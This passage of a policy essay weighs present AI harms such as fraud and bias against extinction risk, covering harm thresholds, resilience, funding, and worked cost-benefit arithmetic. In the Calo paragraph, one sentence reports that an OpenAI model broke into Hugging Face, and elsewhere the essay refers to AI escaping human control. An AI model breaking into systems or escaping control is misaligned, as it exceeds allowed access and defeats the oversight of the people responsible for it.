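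Raman and colleagues would divide responsibility for cumulative harms, which some people would leave entirely to governments. Researchers and civil society would assess how severe the harms are, regulators would decide how much is acceptable, and developers would keep their models within those limits. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that outsiders should set the thresholds. This division makes sense because companies shouldn't decide how much fraud the public must tolerate, and governments can't quickly change a model's safeguards.

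A public body would also have to run a load-based trigger. Security firms are unlikely to share their customer records with developers, and if only one developer restricted its model, it would lose customers to the others. The same body could collect reports from competing developers, set a limit on their combined harm and check their claims about restricted access. Anterola and colleagues found that no existing law empowers any authority to enforce a minimum standard of this kind across companies.

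California's law could still give a voluntary promise some force, because it penalises a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote an aggregate threshold into its framework, the state might be able to enforce it. For that reason, the company's lawyers might advise against including one.

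## Do the two priorities compete for the same effort?

How much the two priorities compete depends on what people fund, and on whether the money and attention would otherwise have gone to the other priority. An analyst who spends a week adding up fraud losses can't spend that week testing whether a model could help someone make a virus. But a network of laboratories that watches for new diseases can detect both ordinary outbreaks and engineered pandemics.

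### Extinction or present harms

In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). People who put catastrophe first usually point to the size of the worst outcomes and argue that nobody recovers from extinction. They can still consider fraud and bias important, but they think these harms leave people alive to deal with them.

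Many researchers in AI ethics object to this order. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that AI's harms "are real and present" and follow from what people and companies do with automated systems. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The researcher Deborah Raji, quoted in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*, asked why something had to be an "existential risk" to matter.

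The law professor Ryan Calo argued in Undark in 2023 that companies find it cheaper to warn about a hypothetical extinction than to deal with bias, surveillance and lost jobs, and that the warnings also advertise how powerful their products are. He accepted that people could in theory attend to both, but wrote that "money and attention are finite". He also saw no obvious path from the models of 2023 to an AI that could evade every attempt to contain it. That view looks weaker since one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but his point about companies' incentives doesn't depend on it.

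*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows that the distraction argument holds only if talk of extinction causes something, such as more hype and investment, that takes effort away from current harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting rush made people worry about extinction. It does accept that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

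### Resilience first

Another answer is to spend less time ranking the harms and more time helping society withstand them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody can give a well-founded probability of AI catastrophe, because there is no set of similar past events and no precise model to calculate it from. They also distrust nonproliferation policies, which keep powerful AI in few hands, because these can fail all at once if someone leaks a model's weights.

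"AI as Normal Technology" prefers measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be like, such as early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and legal protection for whistleblowers. It also favours some measures, including open releases of models, that it acknowledges might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A bigger budget wouldn't resolve this conflict between the two priorities. An open release can help a hospital defend its computer systems, but nobody can take the model back if it proves dangerous.

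*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of measures people can take once a dangerous AI ability has spread: avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), limit who can open sensitive files (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief learns less (remedy). For attacks on infrastructure, the remedies include compensation, backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. The paper proposes these measures as a complement to limits on the models themselves.

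Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that the time to prepare is limited. A new ability usually appears first in a few expensive models and later becomes cheap and widely available. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer, which governments could use to help utilities improve their security, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery from a major cyberattack. She warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, and she doesn't offer adaptation as an answer to AI systems seizing control.

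The buffer between the best models and publicly available ones may already be short. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, put it at a few months at most. If it is four months and a good incident responder takes two years to train, training has to start twenty months before the best model is built for responders to be ready when comparable models become public.

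Kapoor and Narayanan say governments haven't done more to build resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by executive order. This difficulty is also the main practical weakness of their position, which requires the most from governments they describe as bad at ordinary policymaking.

Still, people can support resilience without sharing Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects their premise but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up. Resilience also doesn't replace consumer law. Jotwell, a journal of legal commentary, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against existing harms such as deepfakes.

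### Some of each

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, is trying such a mix. *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba, 2026) lists four areas for its grants: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for organisations that can't afford much of it, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In June, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants.

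Almost anyone could agree to work on both priorities, so a mixed portfolio is hard to judge until someone states how much effort each should get, which Zaremba doesn't do. Climate policy at least has an estimate of actual spending. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD figure that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, which means reducing the damage from climate change rather than the emissions that cause it.

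### Five headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were split evenly between Britain and the United States.

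Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

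The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, the expected impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the fall narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for multiple tests. The larger third experiment showed no such fall. In all the groups, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

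This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and says people should generally assume that such claims are false, which is more than these experiments can support. Reading five headlines is different from following years of news coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly without giving anything up, whereas a finance minister with $100 million or a legislative committee with ten days for hearings has to divide the money or time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

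Evidence about political attention is limited and mixed. In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered fraud, bias, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were about extreme dangers. The hosts said existing international and national processes were better suited to the nearer harms.

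Drawing attention to present harms may even help people who care mainly about catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, but that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigning on jobs could therefore win more support for AI regulation, though it would reduce the risk of extinction only if the resulting rules also addressed that risk.

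### Where the money goes

No dataset appears to divide money or staff between the two aims. The closest is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers 13 funders of AI safety. The largest, Coefficient Giving, gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. The 13 estimates for 2026 add up to roughly $1.85 billion, but some grants appear twice and many figures are guesses. Coefficient's $1 billion is also its allocation for catastrophic risks, which may include some that don't involve AI.

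In October 2025, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a joint programme on present harms. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, they will spend $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, on democracy, education, culture, work and security.

The eighteen-to-one comparison of funding for catastrophe and ordinary harms leaves out banks' fraud departments, consumer regulators, police forces and courts, which spend far more on ordinary harms than these foundations do. It also counts the OpenAI Foundation's work on young people as AI safety. Humanity AI shows that donors could still raise new money for present harms two years after the extinction statement, but nobody can observe what they would have pledged without that statement.

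The two priorities probably compete more for people than for money. A donor can double a budget in a year, but an engineer hired to guard an AI developer's model weights might otherwise have led a hospital's recovery from a cyberattack.

### Which measures serve both aims?

| Measure | Use against moderate harms | Use against a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Spare incident responders | Shorter waits for hospitals and firms under attack | Faster repair of power or payment systems |
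| Faster patching | Fewer victims of ransomware | Fewer ways into critical infrastructure |
| Disease surveillance | Earlier warning of ordinary outbreaks | Earlier warning of an engineered pandemic |
| Protecting model weights | Little, while criminals can download other models | Keeps the strongest models from terrorists and hostile states |
| Alignment research | Some, if it makes everyday AI agents more reliable | Reduces the chance that AI escapes human control |
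| Fraud redress | Returns victims' money | Almost none |
| Consumer protection | Safer products, and compensation when they fail | Almost none |

Spare responders, faster patching and disease surveillance help reduce moderate harms and prevent catastrophes, so people who disagree about the risk of extinction can still agree to fund them. Among catastrophes, these measures mostly help with those that people cause by misusing AI. Extra security teams would do little against a system that had already escaped its developers' control, and there is no good substitute for alignment research in addressing that danger.

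*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of today's AI can magnify other existential risks. If that is right, the "almost none" entries are too low. Refunding fraud victims, for example, might help preserve the public trust that a government needs in a pandemic. That is plausible, but stockpiling masks is a more direct way to prepare for a pandemic.

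### The next $10 million

Someone with a fixed budget should put the next unit of effort wherever it averts the most expected harm, which doesn't require deciding which risk is largest. The best choice can be a smaller risk that few people are working on.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening this year and would cost $300 billion, for an expected loss of $3 billion. Many people already work on preventing it, so another $10 million would cut the chance only to 0.995%, averting $15 million of expected loss. Suppose also that AI-enabled fraud costs $1 billion a year and few people work on it. The first $10 million spent on reducing fraud would avert $50 million of losses, the second $30 million and the third $10 million. The first two $10 million grants should therefore go to reducing fraud and the third to preventing the catastrophe, even though the catastrophe's expected loss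 is three times as large.

Another option is a team of responders that costs $10 million and averts $9 million of loss from ordinary attacks and $8 million of expected loss from the catastrophe. The total of $17 million is more than another grant aimed only at the catastrophe would avert, but less than either of the first two grants for fraud would. A measure that serves both aims shouldn't automatically come first, because it may serve neither very well.

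The result depends heavily on how much the catastrophe would cost. If the catastrophe might be permanent, $300 billion is far too low. At ten times that figure, the same small cut in its probability would avert $150 million of expected loss, more than any grant for fraud would. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that the 1% is a guess, and that such guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. This kind of reasoning therefore can't settle the dispute over extinction, but it does show that both sides need to estimate how much the next grant would achieve, as well as how bad each outcome would be.

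It also explains why two sensible funders might choose differently. A foundation could find that governments and banks already spend heavily on fraud, while hardly anyone pays for alignment research outside AI companies. A finance minister could find that donors already fund alignment research adequately, but no one will pay for spare incident responders.

### Do small crises drain responders or train them?

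Constant small crises may occupy the people needed for a large one. FEMA had almost no field staff to spare after the hurricanes of autumn 2024, and if a major cyberattack had come in October 2026, many security firms would already have been fully booked. On this view, even someone who cares only about catastrophes should want fewer moderate harms.

The reply is that handling small crises also prepares people for large ones. A team that has restored forty hospitals after ransomware attacks will know what to do when an attack shuts down four hundred, while a team that has only practised on paper may not. In a related argument, RAND suggests that as AI accidents and misuse become more common, the ability to manage them may become a national advantage.

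Both effects can be real, and which one is larger probably depends on the load. For example, a team of 100 responders might all stay through a busy but manageable year and become 10% faster, so they can do the work of 110. In an overloaded year, they might learn enough to become 20% faster, but thirty of them resign and beginners who work at half speed take their places. The seventy veterans then do the work of 84 and the beginners the work of 15, so the team's capacity falls from 100 to 99.

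Nobody seems to have measured this trade-off for AI incidents. Practice also helps only with similar emergencies, so a team that had handled forty ransomware attacks would have learned very little about containing a biological virus.
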